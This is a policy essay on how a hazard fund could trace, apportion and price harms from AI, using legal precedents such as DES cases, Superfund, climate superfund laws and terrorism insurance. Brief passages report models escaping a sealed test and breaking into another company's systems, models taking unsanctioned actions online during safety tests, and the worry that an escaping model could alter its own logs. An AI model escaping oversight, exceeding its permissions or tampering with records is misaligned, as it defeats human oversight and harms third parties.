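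There is also a person who meant to do the damage. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that few precedents define who is liable for harm by rogue AI agents, and that a model's behavior depends on both its developer and its user. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told her that the law hasn't settled whether AI companies are responsible for securing their models against contributing to harm. Even if Congress could prove that a model was involved, it would have to weigh the AI company's responsibility against that of a criminal, which it didn't have to do when it made coal companies pay for black lung.

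### An outbreak with some help from AI

After an engineered pandemic, it would be hard to show that AI played any part in the outbreak. Diagnosing patients may be easier than it is with black lung, because laboratories can sequence the pathogen and test for it.

The work behind a biological experiment can be split among several parties, none of whom has full information about it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Rethinking Insurance and Legal Responsibility for AI-Enabled Biology*, published in October 2026, describes a case in which the AI developer understands the model's abilities, the researcher knows why the work is being done, and the laboratory runs the experiment. An attacker would make the work harder to piece together by hiding the purpose of the questions put to the model.

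Suppose investigators find that the attacker behind an outbreak asked an AI model 30 questions about growing a virus. A textbook would have answered 25 of them, and the answers to the other five saved the attacker perhaps three months of failed experiments. It would be hard to say whether the model caused the outbreak, because without it the attacker might have given up or might have succeeded a little later. Data about patients, however extensive, would not show which.

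Uncertainty about whether AI caused an outbreak is the same for every victim. A coal fund has to assess each miner's lungs, while a commission could investigate the origin of an outbreak once and apply its finding to everyone who fell ill. Congress could also write a presumption in advance, for example that AI caused an outbreak if the person who made the pathogen had obtained specific AI help that developers are supposed to block. This seems more promising than any presumption about individual victims, but it requires investigators to find the attacker, and governments still disagree about the origin of COVID-19.

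The number of claimants would be a problem even if the investigation succeeded. The Nuclear Threat Initiative points out that an infectious release can spread across borders and keep causing harm without further action by the laboratory, and that some losses may appear later with no clear causal connection. A fund would have to decide whether to pay a restaurant in Brazil that closed because of an outbreak that began in Ohio. The coal program stays manageable by excluding people such as a miner's spouse who got sick from washing the miner's clothes. An AI fund would need similar exclusions, which could leave out most of the people affected.

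### Jobs and institutions

AI can also do gradual damage by replacing workers or by filling public debate with convincing falsehoods. This isn't an AI catastrophe, because there is no single event, but people who lose their livelihoods may well ask a fund for help.

A translator whose income falls by half may have lost clients to AI, to cheaper translators abroad or to a weak economy, and the loss looks the same in each case. A fund couldn't presume the cause from exposure, as the US black lung program does for miners with disabling lung disease and 15 years underground, because nearly everyone works in an economy that uses AI. It is also unclear who should pay, since the client who stopped hiring translators made that decision and kept much of the saving. Damage to institutions is even harder to compensate. If voters stop believing genuine news, no individual voter has a loss that a claims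 examiner could measure.

Governments can already help people without tracing the cause of their losses. Unemployment insurance pays laid-off workers whether the cause was automation, competition or a recession. A tax on AI companies could help finance such a program, but the program would not need a presumption of causation, which would only lead to disputes.

### What logs could settle

Developers and governments could make some of these harms easier to trace. Developers could log what their models do, mark models so that investigators can identify them, and report serious incidents promptly. Victims often discover a cyberattack within weeks or months, so developers would need to keep records for a few years, rather than the decades needed to trace harms from coal.

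Logs should help most when a developer loses control of a model on its own systems. If the model escapes supervision there and damages other companies' networks, there may be little doubt whose model it was. The main danger is that a model capable of evading its developer might also alter the logs, so someone would have to store a copy where the model can't reach it.

Logs should also help when criminals use a closed model, one that runs only on computers the developer or its partners control. Investigators who know when an attack took place and what code it used can ask developers to search for matching requests. Resold access can hide the attacker's identity, but a fund only needs to know which model was used, and the reseller's account can still show that. But when developers keep the only copy of the logs, they control the evidence against themselves. A public body or an independent company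 would have to keep records for AI, as the Social Security Administration does for miners, and privacy advocates would reasonably object to anyone storing millions of people's conversations for years.

Incident reports, which California's SB 53 already requires, can start the search for a cause, but they don't preserve the evidence. In October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, a new federal task force told AI companies that they "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models." It also threatened consequences, which Eastland describes as unspecified. But a company can report only what it notices, and a developer whose model supplied one step of a larger attack may see nothing unusual.

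For an engineered outbreak, logs are useful once investigators have a suspect, because they can show what the suspect asked and how the model responded. They are much less useful for finding the suspect, since many students and researchers ask innocent questions about viruses. For job losses, logs would show that a company used AI, which nobody disputes, but not whether it would otherwise have kept its staff.

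Open-weight models are the biggest gap in tracing harms to their cause. A developer could build a hidden mark into a model that investigators might recognize if they seized an attacker's computer. But investigators often have only the damage to examine, and users can modify a model they have downloaded, perhaps enough to remove the mark.

Lawmakers could still write a useful presumption for closed models. If forensic evidence pointed to a developer's model and the developer could not produce its logs, the fund could presume that the model was involved. This would give developers a reason to keep records. The rule would almost never apply to developers of open models, who have no logs to produce. If attackers turned to cheap open models, the companies that keep records would therefore still pay for most traceable attacks.

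## Dividing the charge among AI developers

When investigators know that AI helped cause a disaster but can't tell whose model it was, a fund still has to decide whom to bill. American judges and legislators have faced similar problems with drugs, polluted land, greenhouse gases and nuclear reactors. Each time, they split the cost in proportion to something they could count, such as pills sold or tons emitted. This is fair when one pill or ton does as much harm as another, but AI models can differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

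### The same pill from 200 companies

From 1941 to 1971, drug companies sold a synthetic estrogen called DES to pregnant women to prevent miscarriages. The drug could cause cancer in their daughters, but the cancer took at least 10 or 12 years to appear. By then many families couldn't find out which company had made the mother's pills, because about 200 companies had sold DES using the same formula. Judith Sindell, who had developed a malignant bladder tumor, sued 11 of them. The trial court dismissed her case because she couldn't name the company that had made her mother's pills.

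In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California allowed Judith Sindell to take her case to trial even though she couldn't identify which company had made the pills her mother took. The court already had a rule for cases where the culprit was unknown. In a 1948 case, two hunters had fired carelessly toward a third man, and nobody could tell whose shot had hit his eye. Each hunter had to pay unless he could prove that the shot wasn't his. But Sindell's appeal involved only five of the 200 companies that had made the drug, so the one that made her mother's pills might not have been in court.

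The court therefore treated each company's share of DES sales as the probability that it had made the pills. If Sindell sued companies that together held a substantial share of the market, each would owe damages in proportion to its own share unless it proved that it hadn't made the pills. One company had already avoided liability by showing that it started making DES after she was born.

Suppose 1,000 women each suffer $1 million in harm, and one company sold 30 percent of the pills. It pays each woman $300,000, or $300 million in total. With perfect records, it would instead have owed $1 million to each of the roughly 300 women its pills harmed and nothing to the others, which also comes to about $300 million.

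This works only if the pills are equally dangerous. Write s for a company's share of sales and r for the average harm done by one of its pills. The company's true share of the harm is

s × r ÷ (the sum of s × r for all companies),

which equals s only when r is the same for everyone. Since every company followed one formula, the court could ignore r.

Justice Richardson objected in dissent that a company might have to pay for an injury it probably hadn't caused, and that the cost would fall on whichever companies plaintiffs could sue in California. He thought the legislature should deal with the problem, and pointed to a proposal to compensate victims from a tax on all manufacturers, which would have been a hazard fund.

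The frontier AI industry is much smaller than the DES industry, and in that respect it resembles the blasting cap industry, which was at issue in another case the court discussed. Thirteen children injured by blasting caps in the 1950s sued six manufacturers that made up nearly the whole American industry and had left some of their safety work to a trade association. A federal court reasoned that the companies controlled the risk together, so if the children could show that one of the six had made the caps, each company would have to prove that it had not made them. This theory might fit a few frontier developers with common safety standards. But the children still had to address the possibility that the caps came from Canada, and victims of an AI catastrophe would have the same problem if a foreign model might have caused the harm.

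### A railroad's share of a poisoned lot

Superfund usually relies on joint and several liability, which lets the government collect the whole cost of a cleanup from any one responsible party. That party can then try to recover the others' shares. If some of them are bankrupt, a company connected to the site bears the loss before taxpayers do.

A company can limit what it owes by showing that the harm is divisible. According to the Federal Bar Association (2010), harm is divisible if a court has a reasonable way to estimate how much each cause contributed. The law has long allowed such estimates in simpler disputes. If two farmers' cows trample a field, a court can divide the damage in proportion to the number of cows each farmer let escape.

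The Supreme Court applied the test in Burlington Northern (2009), a case about a chemical distributor in Arvin, California, that let pesticides leak into the ground for 28 years. The distributor owned most of its site but leased 0.9 acres from two railroads. By 1989 it was insolvent, and by 1998 the state and federal governments had spent more than $8 million on the cleanup.

The trial judge estimated the railroads' share by multiplying three numbers. Their parcel was 19 percent of the site, the distributor had leased it for a little under half of its years in business, and the relevant chemicals there accounted for about two-thirds of the contamination. The product was about 6 percent, which the judge raised to 9 percent to allow for error. An appeals court found the evidence insufficient and made the railroads liable for everything, but the Supreme Court restored the 9 percent. It also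 ruled that Shell, which had sold some of the pesticides, owed nothing.

The railroads therefore owed about $720,000 of the first $8 million, and no solvent party was left to pay the rest. A judge can thus divide the bill fairly among the companies and still leave the public with most of it. The law firm Goodwin warned in *Supreme Court Endorses Apportionment of Liability and Clarifies Arranger Liability* (2009) that the decision left the government with a "substantial orphan share." Allen Matkins, another law firm, uses the term for the shares of parties that are dead, defunct or insolvent.

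The judge in Arvin accounted for differences in danger by counting only the chemicals that needed cleaning up. He could do this because chemists can test soil. The harm from an AI-enabled attack would be harder to divide. When an attacker uses several models in turn, the attack might have failed if any one of them had been unavailable, and the number of requests to each model would be a poor measure of its importance. Under Superfund's rule, a developer who couldn't offer a reasonable way to divide the harm would be liable for all of it.

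### Charging by the ton

In 2024 Vermont and New York passed the first climate superfund laws. Georgetown Law's *The Pending Fate of Climate Superfund Statutes* traces them to the federal Superfund. They charge fossil fuel companies for the cost of adapting to climate change, such as better drainage and flood defenses. New York wants $75 billion over 25 years from companies responsible for more than 1 billion tons of greenhouse gases between 2000 and 2024. As *New York appeals climate Superfund rulings* (2026) explains, each company would pay in proportion to its emissions, and the state would not have to show fault. A company with 8 percent of the emissions would owe $6 billion, or $240 million a year. Vermont's law also sets the threshold at 1 billion tons, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States of America v. State of Vermont*.

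The charge for emissions is even easier to divide than the charge for DES. Only one company made any given pill, so the others had no part in the harm it did, but every large oil producer contributed something to the warming behind a flood in Albany. Carbon dioxide mixes throughout the atmosphere, so a ton from Texas warms New York as much as a ton from Kuwait. That makes r the same for every company, and a company's share of the tons is a good measure of its share of the harm.

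The laws are in legal trouble for other reasons. On August 31, 2026, Chief US District Judge Brenda Sannes struck down New York's law. *Court Deals A Blow To New York's Climate Superfund Law* (Drugmand, 2026) reports that Sannes considered it a way of regulating emissions, which the federal Clean Air Act does not leave to the states. A second federal judge ruled against the law in September, and New York is appealing both decisions.

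Vermont's law was still before a court in September, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Vermont's lawyers had argued in March that the state was using its traditional powers (WTOP, *Vermont defends its landmark climate superfund law against Trump administration lawsuit*, 2026). But the appeals court precedent that guided Sannes also binds Vermont's judge, and Jones Day predicts that opponents will rely heavily on the New York ruling (*Federal Court Holds New York's Climate Superfund Law Preempted by CAA*, 2026).

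A US Supreme Court ruling may make all of this out of date. In October the Court heard a case about whether local governments can sue fossil fuel producers, and the justices seemed split, according to ABC News' *Justices divided over climate change case and liability for oil producers* (2026).

According to Holland & Knight, Judge Sannes also held that New York could not bill any foreign producer, because that would intrude on foreign affairs. Unlike the Clean Air Act, which does not concern AI, this reason could affect a state's AI fund. A state that charged a Chinese developer for training a model in China would invite the same objection. A federal fund would probably avoid it, but would still have to get the developer to pay.

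### Charging by the reactor

The Price-Anderson Act divides the charge more simply, by counting reactors. If damage from a nuclear accident exceeds the plant's insurance, the owners of other large US reactors owe retrospective premiums, charged after an accident instead of before it. The maximum premium is the same for every reactor, so a regulator doesn't have to estimate how much each one adds to the risk. Equal charges are easier to defend for reactors than for most machines, because one federal agency licenses them all and owners can't hide a reactor or split it in two.

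AI has no obvious unit to charge by that is equivalent to a nuclear reactor. If a fund charged per model, a developer could combine several models into one to pay less. If it charged per company, a startup would owe as much as a rival ten times its size.

### What a fund could count

The charge could be divided by **training compute**, the number of calculations used to train a model. This is an obvious candidate because more compute usually makes a model more capable, and developers have to buy or rent the chips, which leaves records. But compute measures only the amount of training, not its purpose, so a developer who used extra compute to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests would owe slightly more.

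**Revenue** is easier to check, because companies already report it, and it roughly tracks their ability to pay. Justice Richardson criticized reasoning based on ability to pay in *Sindell*, calling a defendant's wealth "an unreliable indicator of fault." Revenue also misses some dangerous models. For example, a developer might lose control of a model it had used only for its own research and never sold.

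**Usage** is the measure closest to the count of DES pills. A fund could measure how many requests each model answers or how much text it produces. But a model that answers a billion requests for help with email may be less dangerous than one that answers ten about growing a virus. A fund also can't count requests to a model that people run on their own computers.

A **risk formula** combines several measures. In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes that other frontier developers cover damages the responsible one can't pay, each in proportion to its riskiness. The formula would approximate riskiness from inputs such as compute, AI product revenue and the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model). Friedman takes the idea from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures US bank deposits and charges banks by a formula based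 on financial and risk measures. He doesn't say how much weight each input should get.

### A $10 billion bill

Weighting by training compute rather than revenue could greatly change a developer's share of the charge. Suppose a cyberattack causes $10 billion in damage, and investigators can show only that one of four developers supplied the model. Developer A has 50 percent of the four developers' combined training compute and 30 percent of their revenue. B has 30 percent of the compute and 20 percent of the revenue, C has 15 percent of the compute and 45 percent of the revenue, and D has 5 percent of each.

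| Developer | By compute | By revenue | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $5.0 billion | $3.0 billion | $2.5 billion |
| B | $3.0 billion | $2.0 billion | $2.5 billion |
| C | $1.5 billion | $4.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| D | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $2.5 billion |

A would lobby for equal shares, B for charges based on revenue, and C for charges based on compute. D would accept either compute or revenue but oppose equal shares, which would multiply its bill by five. A formula that gave compute and revenue equal weight would charge A $4 billion, B $2.5 billion, C $3 billion and D $0.5 billion. Every 10 percentage points of weight moved from compute to revenue would add $300 million to C's charge. Under all of these formulas, each developer would owe the same amount no matter whose model the attackers used.

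Now suppose C could spend $200 million a year on safeguards that would prevent $400 million a year in expected damage, a net benefit to society. The safeguards wouldn't change C's compute, its revenue or the number of developers, so under all three rules C would owe the same share of any bill as before, including the $10 billion.

C would gain a little because such bills would come less often, but its rivals would get most of the benefit. C's share of the $400 million in prevented damage would be $60 million under the compute rule, $100 million with equal shares and $180 million under the revenue rule, all less than the safeguards cost. If the fund instead charged a fixed levy in advance, C would gain even less.

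Friedman says several times that safer developers should owe less, but his formula uses compute, revenue and parameter count, which don't measure safety. A developer could reduce its share by training a smaller model or selling less, but not by making the same model harder to misuse. The formula also shares a weakness that Friedman sees in regulations based on parameter count. They could soon miss dangerous models, because new designs may need fewer parameters to do the same things.

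This gap affects the formula more than the proposal as a whole. In the proposal's main version, the developer that caused the harm pays until it has nothing left, so a developer that expects investigators to trace the harm to it already has some reason to be careful. Friedman offers the three inputs only as examples, and a legislature could add the results of safety tests. Deposit insurers already take bank examiners' ratings into account in a similar way.

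If regulators could measure the danger, they could use the DES equation to adjust each developer's charge for it. Suppose they found that each unit of A's compute carried a quarter as much risk as a unit of its rivals' compute. A's bill under the compute rule would fall from $5 billion to $2 billion. B's would rise to $4.8 billion, C's to $2.4 billion and D's to $0.8 billion. Because the total is fixed, A's rivals would have to pay every dollar it saved, which would give them good reason to challenge its risk rating.

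### Why models are not like tons

Two developers can use the same amount of compute and produce very different risks. One might train its model to refuse questions about pathogens, watch for suspicious users and guard the model against theft, while the other does none of this. If D skipped its safeguards and accounted for half of the total risk, it would owe $5 billion under a rule based on risk, compared with $500 million under either the compute or the revenue rule.

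The danger from a model can also change after its release. The effect of a ton of carbon dioxide emitted in 2005 is well understood, but a model that seemed safe in January may become dangerous in March if someone finds a way around its safeguards. A charge based on past compute would not reflect that change.

A fund also can't add up the risks from different models, because the danger each one adds depends on what the others can already do. Emitting twice as much carbon dioxide puts roughly twice as much of it into the atmosphere. But if nine models will already explain how to make a pathogen, a tenth that does so adds little danger, while the first added a great deal even if it used less compute. To estimate any one developer's contribution, a regulator would have to know what an attacker could have done with everyone else's models.

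### Developers who never get the bill

The $10 billion example assumes that all four developers pay. Suppose B is a foreign company with an open-weight model and refuses to contribute. Under the compute rule, the fund could either leave victims $3 billion short or divide B's share among the others. Dividing it would raise A's bill from $5 billion to $7.1 billion because of where B is located.

The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so exempting open-weight and foreign developers from the charge would leave out some of the most capable models in the world.

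Developers can also go out of business before they are charged. This should happen less often than with coal companies, because a cyberattack does its damage within days or months instead of decades. But downloaded models keep working after their developer closes, and they could cause harm years later. The fund would then have an orphan share, as in Arvin.

A fund would probably exempt small developers because collecting from them costs more than it brings in. New York exempts companies below a threshold of 1 billion tons of emissions, which does little harm because a company that emits few tons causes little warming. But a small AI company could remove the safeguards from a powerful open model and release the result, using very little compute of its own.

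One partial solution is to charge further up the supply chain with a levy on AI chips, similar to Superfund's taxes on basic chemicals. The levy could reach small and open-weight developers, and the fund would get the money before any of them went bankrupt. But foreign developers could buy chips elsewhere, and developers who use the same number of chips would pay the same amount however careful they were.

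### Is rough justice good enough?

The majority in *Sindell* accepted that its shares would be inexact. It thought that careless companies, rather than an innocent victim, should bear the cost of an injury, and that difficulty in dividing the damages was a poor reason to leave her with nothing. Supporters of an AI fund can similarly argue that a hospital that has lost $50 million needs compensation, whether developers are charged by compute or by revenue.

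If the fund's only purpose is compensation, it should charge developers on whichever basis collects money most reliably, which is probably revenue. The companies with the most revenue can best afford to pay, and the government could charge foreign developers on their sales in the United States.

The fairness argument is weaker for AI than it was for DES, because after a single $10 billion disaster there are no other cases to offset errors in dividing the charge. If the attackers used A's model, C would pay $4.5 billion under the revenue rule for another developer's accident. Members of a mutual insurer also pay for one another's accidents, but they agree to join in advance and can insist on standards for one another. Developers who had to pay for their rivals' accidents would reasonably want to insist on standards too.

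Rough justice could also make the problem worse. If closed American developers paid nearly all of the bills, they might raise their prices, and some customers would switch to open models that are only months behind. The effect would be small for one $10 billion bill spread over several years. It could be substantial if the bills were much larger, and it would favor the developers least able to monitor misuse.

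A fund could copy another part of *Sindell* and excuse any developer who proves that its model wasn't involved. Unlike most of these rules, this would reward developers for keeping good logs. Open-weight developers, who have no logs, could rarely prove this. If A and C cleared themselves and B refused to pay, the fund could charge only D, the smallest of the four developers. It could charge D its original $500 million and compensate the victims for only 5 percent of their losses, or charge D the full $10 billion.

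## Setting a rate without a loss history

The four developers in the last example had to divide a $10 billion bill, but a fund that charges developers in advance has to decide how much to collect before there is a bill. For most hazards, insurers and governments routinely do this by looking up what similar accidents have cost. There are no similar accidents to look up for an AI catastrophe that costs $1 trillion.

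### How to price a fire

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 warehouses. Fifty of them burn in an average year, and the average fire costs $400,000. The expected loss is the frequency times the severity, or $20 million a year, which comes to $2,000 per warehouse. The insurer adds a margin of, say, 30 percent for expenses, profit and the risk of a bad year, and charges $2,600. A government can set a levy the same way, dividing the expected loss by tons or barrels instead of warehouses.

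After ten years the insurer has seen about 500 fires, enough to estimate the frequency to within about 9 percent. If it has seen none, the method breaks down. With N events in T years, the usual estimate of the frequency is N/T, and the usual estimate of its variance is N/T². When N is zero, both estimates are zero, which taken literally would mean that there is certainly no risk. The average cost of an event would be zero divided by zero, which is undefined. An insurer that opened last week has no losses on record either, but it still has to charge for the risk.

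### Four quiet years

AI has not caused a $1 trillion loss in the four years since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Under the statistical rule of three, if an event hasn't happened in n years and its rate is constant, one can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 3/n a year. For four years, that limit is 0.75 events a year.

If events arrive independently at a rate of λ a year, the chance of n years without one is e^(−λn), which falls to 5 percent when λn is about 3. The 95 percent upper bound on the annual rate after n years without an event is therefore about 3/n. A hazard that struck three times every four years, on average, would still produce four years in a row without an event about one time in 20. Lowering the upper bound to 1 percent a year would take 300 years without an event.

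Counting something other than years doesn't help. Suppose AI models answered a trillion requests in each of those four years without a catastrophe. The rule of three then puts the risk below 0.75 in a trillion per request. At a trillion requests a year, that limit is again 0.75 events a year, and it rises to three if use quadruples.

Nor do four quiet years settle many arguments. Suppose one analyst thinks the yearly chance of a $1 trillion loss is 0.1 percent, and another thinks it is 10 percent. Four quiet years had a 99.6 percent chance of happening if the first analyst is right and a 66 percent chance if the second is. Someone who began by thinking them equally likely to be right should now favor the first by only about 3 to 2. Yet they would set very different charges:

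| Yearly chance of a $1 trillion loss | Fair charge per year, before any margin |
|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | $1 billion |
| 1 percent | $10 billion |
| 10 percent | $100 billion |

If five developers split the charge equally, each would owe $200 million a year at the low end and $20 billion at the high end. The table also assumes that everyone agrees on the size of the loss. For some hazards the average loss is infinite, so a fair charge can't be calculated even if the frequency is known.

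The bound of 0.75 also assumes that the hazard stays the same, but developers release new models every year. The record of a 2023 chatbot that couldn't carry out a cyberattack is poor evidence about the risk from a 2026 agent that can. If only the latest year's experience counts, the upper bound rises to three events a year. Newer models may also have better safeguards, so older experience could either understate or overstate the risk.

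CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from a Washington think tank, cites an estimate by the broker Gallagher Re that attackers needed more than two years to exploit a newly disclosed software flaw in 2018 and about 10 hours in 2026. Conditions change too quickly for an insurer to average losses across those years, as it would for warehouse fires.

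Near misses can supply some of the missing data. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a sealed test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety-test runs. That gives an observed frequency of about 8 percent for one step in a possible accident. But OpenAI had switched off its models' safety guardrails for the July test, and none of the summer's escapes caused substantial harm. An analyst would still have to guess how often an escape leads to a $1 trillion loss, and a guess of one in 10,000 would produce a charge 100 times as high as a guess of one in a million.

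### Insurers back away from AI

Insurers also have to price AI risk without a loss history, and many prefer not to cover it. CSIS counts more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed in 2026 to exclude AI from upcoming policies. Most used standard wording that became available in January. In April, the news site The Information reported that state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of such requests from subsidiaries of large insurers.

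Some AI exclusions are worded very broadly. W.R. Berkley's excludes any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose coverage because a plaintiff's lawyer mentioned AI in a complaint. Other insurers may only want the option to exclude AI. AIG, for instance, has won permission to do so but has no current plans to use it.

One reason for the retreat is that past AI losses are a poor guide to future ones. They range from the 812 Canadian dollars that a chatbot's false answer cost Air Canada to the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay in a copyright settlement, and an average of the two wouldn't help insurers price either. Insurers also can't easily see how their customers use AI. And they worry that a flaw in one popular model could bring claims from thousands of customers at once, whereas warehouse fires mostly happen one at a time.

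Two insurance law scholars, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, argued in May 2026 that such worries "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted." They point out that existing policies pay some AI claims, and they expect a separate market to develop, as it did for cyberattacks. A few specialist insurers sell AI coverage, with limits of $25 million to $50 million per customer. Those limits are ample for most chatbot mistakes, but a $1 trillion loss is 20,000 times the higher one.

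An exclusion shows only that an insurer can't or won't price a risk. It includes no estimate of that risk, so a hazard fund can't copy a rate from the private market. To build a better record, CSIS suggests a federal database of AI incidents. It would resemble the aviation system, in which pilots and air traffic controllers file tens of thousands of reports a year in return for anonymity and some protection from punishment. Within a few years, the database could help insurers price common failures, but for the largest losses it would mostly add reports of near misses.

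### How terrorism insurers cope

Insurers have retreated like this before. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, cost them about $59 billion in 2024 dollars, they began to exclude terrorism from commercial policies. In 2002 Congress required them to offer terrorism coverage and promised that the government would share the largest losses. Congress originally set the program to end in 2005. It wanted to give insurers time to gather data and build the capacity to cover terrorism themselves (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

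Congress has since renewed the program four times, and it now runs through 2027. Large attacks are still too rare for insurers to learn enough from past losses. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026), this calls for other approaches, such as modeling. One is the data call, an annual survey in which Treasury asks insurers what a hypothetical attack would cost them.

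Treasury writes a new scenario every year (Federal Register, 2026) and publishes details such as the time, location and extent of the damage. Insurers work out what they would owe on policies in force in the affected area. They then divide the loss among their customers, themselves, their reinsurers (companies that insure insurers) and the government. An outside statistical firm collects the answers and removes identifying details before Treasury adds them up. The complete form, which also covers premiums and policies, takes about 90 hours to fill in.

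Most insurers have to take part, and at least 90 percent do, according to Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026). Treasury estimates that the 2026 response rate was at least 99.7 percent among larger domestic insurers, measured by premiums. The rate among small insurers is known only to exceed 74 percent, but they don't have to answer the scenario question.

In the 2026 scenario from the U.S. Treasury's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program 2026 Data Call* (2026), terrorists seize a fully fueled cargo jet leaving Dulles airport and blow it up about 70 meters above Ashburn, Virginia, home to the world's largest cluster of data centers. The explosion damages everything within 500 meters, including 11 data centers and an energy substation. At the same moment, malware shuts down a large cloud provider across the United States. A quarter of its services return after 18 hours and the last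 quarter after a week. Treasury instructs insurers to assume that 40 percent of the workers they cover in the blast zone die.

The insurers' answers add up to about $14.6 billion in insured losses. Roughly $12.9 billion of that would come from cyber policies, mainly because businesses far from Virginia would lose income while the cloud was down. The previous year's scenario, an attack in Newark, New Jersey, came to only $1.5 billion. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit cite a much worse case, in which an attack on nuclear power plants releases a large amount of radioactive material and causes losses above $240 billion.

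These totals are rough. For 2026, Treasury told each insurer to assume the failure of whichever large cloud provider would cost it the most. Insurers may have picked different providers, in which case the total overstates the cost of losing any one of them. But it also omits legal liability, small insurers' losses and uninsured losses.

The bigger limitation for setting a levy is that Treasury doesn't ask how likely the attack is. The fair charge for the Ashburn attack is $146 million a year if its annual chance is 1 percent, but about $1.5 million if the chance is 1 in 10,000. The insurers' work gives no reason to prefer either figure.

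Treasury has used commercial software that estimates probabilities for cyberattacks. The software simulates attacks thousands of times and calculates, for example, the yearly loss that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring. But its results depend on its assumptions about attackers. CSIS argues that nearly every cyber pricing model assumes sophisticated attacks are expensive to run, which AI is making less true.

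### A data call for AI

Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit proposed in August 2026 that the US government run a similar exercise for AI catastrophes. Existing AI war games don't usually end with hundreds of insurers calculating the damage. Unlike private organizers, the government can compel insurers to take part. A 2023 exercise by the insurance market Lloyd's had 57 participating firms, while the terrorism data call involved an estimated 700 or more in 2017. The data call is also cheap, since the whole terrorism program costs $4 million to $7 million a year to run.

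They accept that an AI catastrophe could be global and could set off others, which would make it much harder to model than one explosion in Virginia. They reply that the damage would often be familiar, since insurers already know how to estimate the cost of a hospital closing or a port shutting down, whether or not AI was the cause. This is convincing for losses in the billions, but less so for a pandemic that kills millions of people, where most of the harm would fall outside any commercial policy.

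Insurers answer the terrorism question by checking what they have promised to pay. An insurer that has excluded AI from its policies may correctly report zero losses from an AI catastrophe, however much damage its customers would suffer. An AI data call would therefore have to ask about total damage instead of insured losses, and insurers have less experience estimating that.

### Putting odds on stories

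Setting a rate requires a probability as well as an estimate of the damage. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes getting both from underwriters, the people who price insurance. A government agency, an insurer or a nonprofit would write a detailed story about an AI catastrophe, and underwriters would estimate how often such an event might occur and how much it would cost. The organization would add their estimates to those for events that have happened, publish the result and repeat the process with another story.

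Behind this process is a division of catastrophes into three kinds: those that people have observed, those that they have imagined but not observed, and those that nobody has imagined. Every new story moves an event out of the third group and lets someone price it. If λ is an event's yearly frequency and ξ is its average cost, the estimated yearly loss is

the sum of λ × ξ for observed events + the sum of λ × ξ for imagined events.

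Unimagined events are missing from this total because there is no way to include them.

Suppose underwriters consider two scenarios: a power grid collapse with a 1 percent yearly chance and a cost of $200 billion, and an engineered outbreak with a 0.1 percent yearly chance and a cost of $3 trillion. The expected yearly losses are $2 billion and $3 billion, so a fund would need $5 billion a year before any margin. An analyst who looked only at past events would charge nothing. One who recognized a quarter of the risk without the scenarios would charge $1.25 billion, which is $3.75 billion too little.

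But "too little" here means less than the underwriters' estimate, which the model uses as its standard of comparison. The model assumes that the underwriters' errors average out to zero. If they instead tend to put the chance of disaster ten times too high, the right charge in this example is $500 million, and the analyst who mostly ignored the stories comes closer to it. So the mathematics shows how much speculation adds to the estimate, but it shows that the addition is an improvement only if the underwriters' errors do average out to zero.

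Carpenter and colleagues partly address this by separating the people who write the stories from the people who price them. A writer who has spent a month making a catastrophe convincing may start to believe in it, but an underwriter who had no part in writing it can still assign it a probability near zero. They also consider what happens if the underwriters are as frightened as the writers. The process could then lead a regulator to ban or delay AI without good reason, and an analyst who never speculated might do better.

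The separation should reduce exaggeration, but underwriters would still lack feedback. An underwriter who misjudges warehouse fires loses money within a year or two and learns from it, but one who puts the risk of a grid collapse at 1 percent instead of 0.1 percent may retire before anyone can tell which figure was right.

In the model, the first rounds of speculation help the most, and further rounds are worthwhile as long as the next story is worth more than it costs to write. More detailed stories also make the loss estimates less noisy. These results assume that catastrophes arrive independently and that their average loss is finite. The paper acknowledges that real attacks could come in clusters, for instance after someone finds a new way to break into computers. It also says that a misaligned AI system might choose harms that people haven't thought of, and suggests keeping some stories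 secret for that reason. Secrecy would prevent the rest of society from learning from those stories.

### Asking experts for a number

AI researchers and executives have offered many probabilities, but these are hard to turn into a rate. In April 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, put the chance of an AI takeover at 10 to 20 percent. That September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25 percent chance of things going very badly. The same month, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a book about superhuman AI called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that probabilities of AI catastrophe have no meaningful basis. Other warnings don't include a number. In May 2026 the International Monetary Fund called AI-driven cyberattacks a threat to financial stability,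 which may be right but doesn't provide a probability to multiply by a $1 trillion loss.

Statements like Amodei's 25 percent estimate leave out details that greatly affect the charge. Spread evenly over 10 years, 25 percent is about 2.8 percent a year, so the annual charge for a $1 trillion loss would be about $28 billion. Over 50 years, it is about 0.6 percent a year, and the charge would be about $6 billion. It is also unclear whether "very badly" means $1 trillion in damage or something far worse.

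A government could ask a more precise question, such as how likely a model trained with a given amount of computing power is to cause a particular disaster within a year. Trout proposes regularly surveying independent experts and AI developers on such questions, and using their answers to set a fee that would also help pay for safety research. Developers know their own models best, but they would have a reason to understate the risk, because high estimates would raise their fees.

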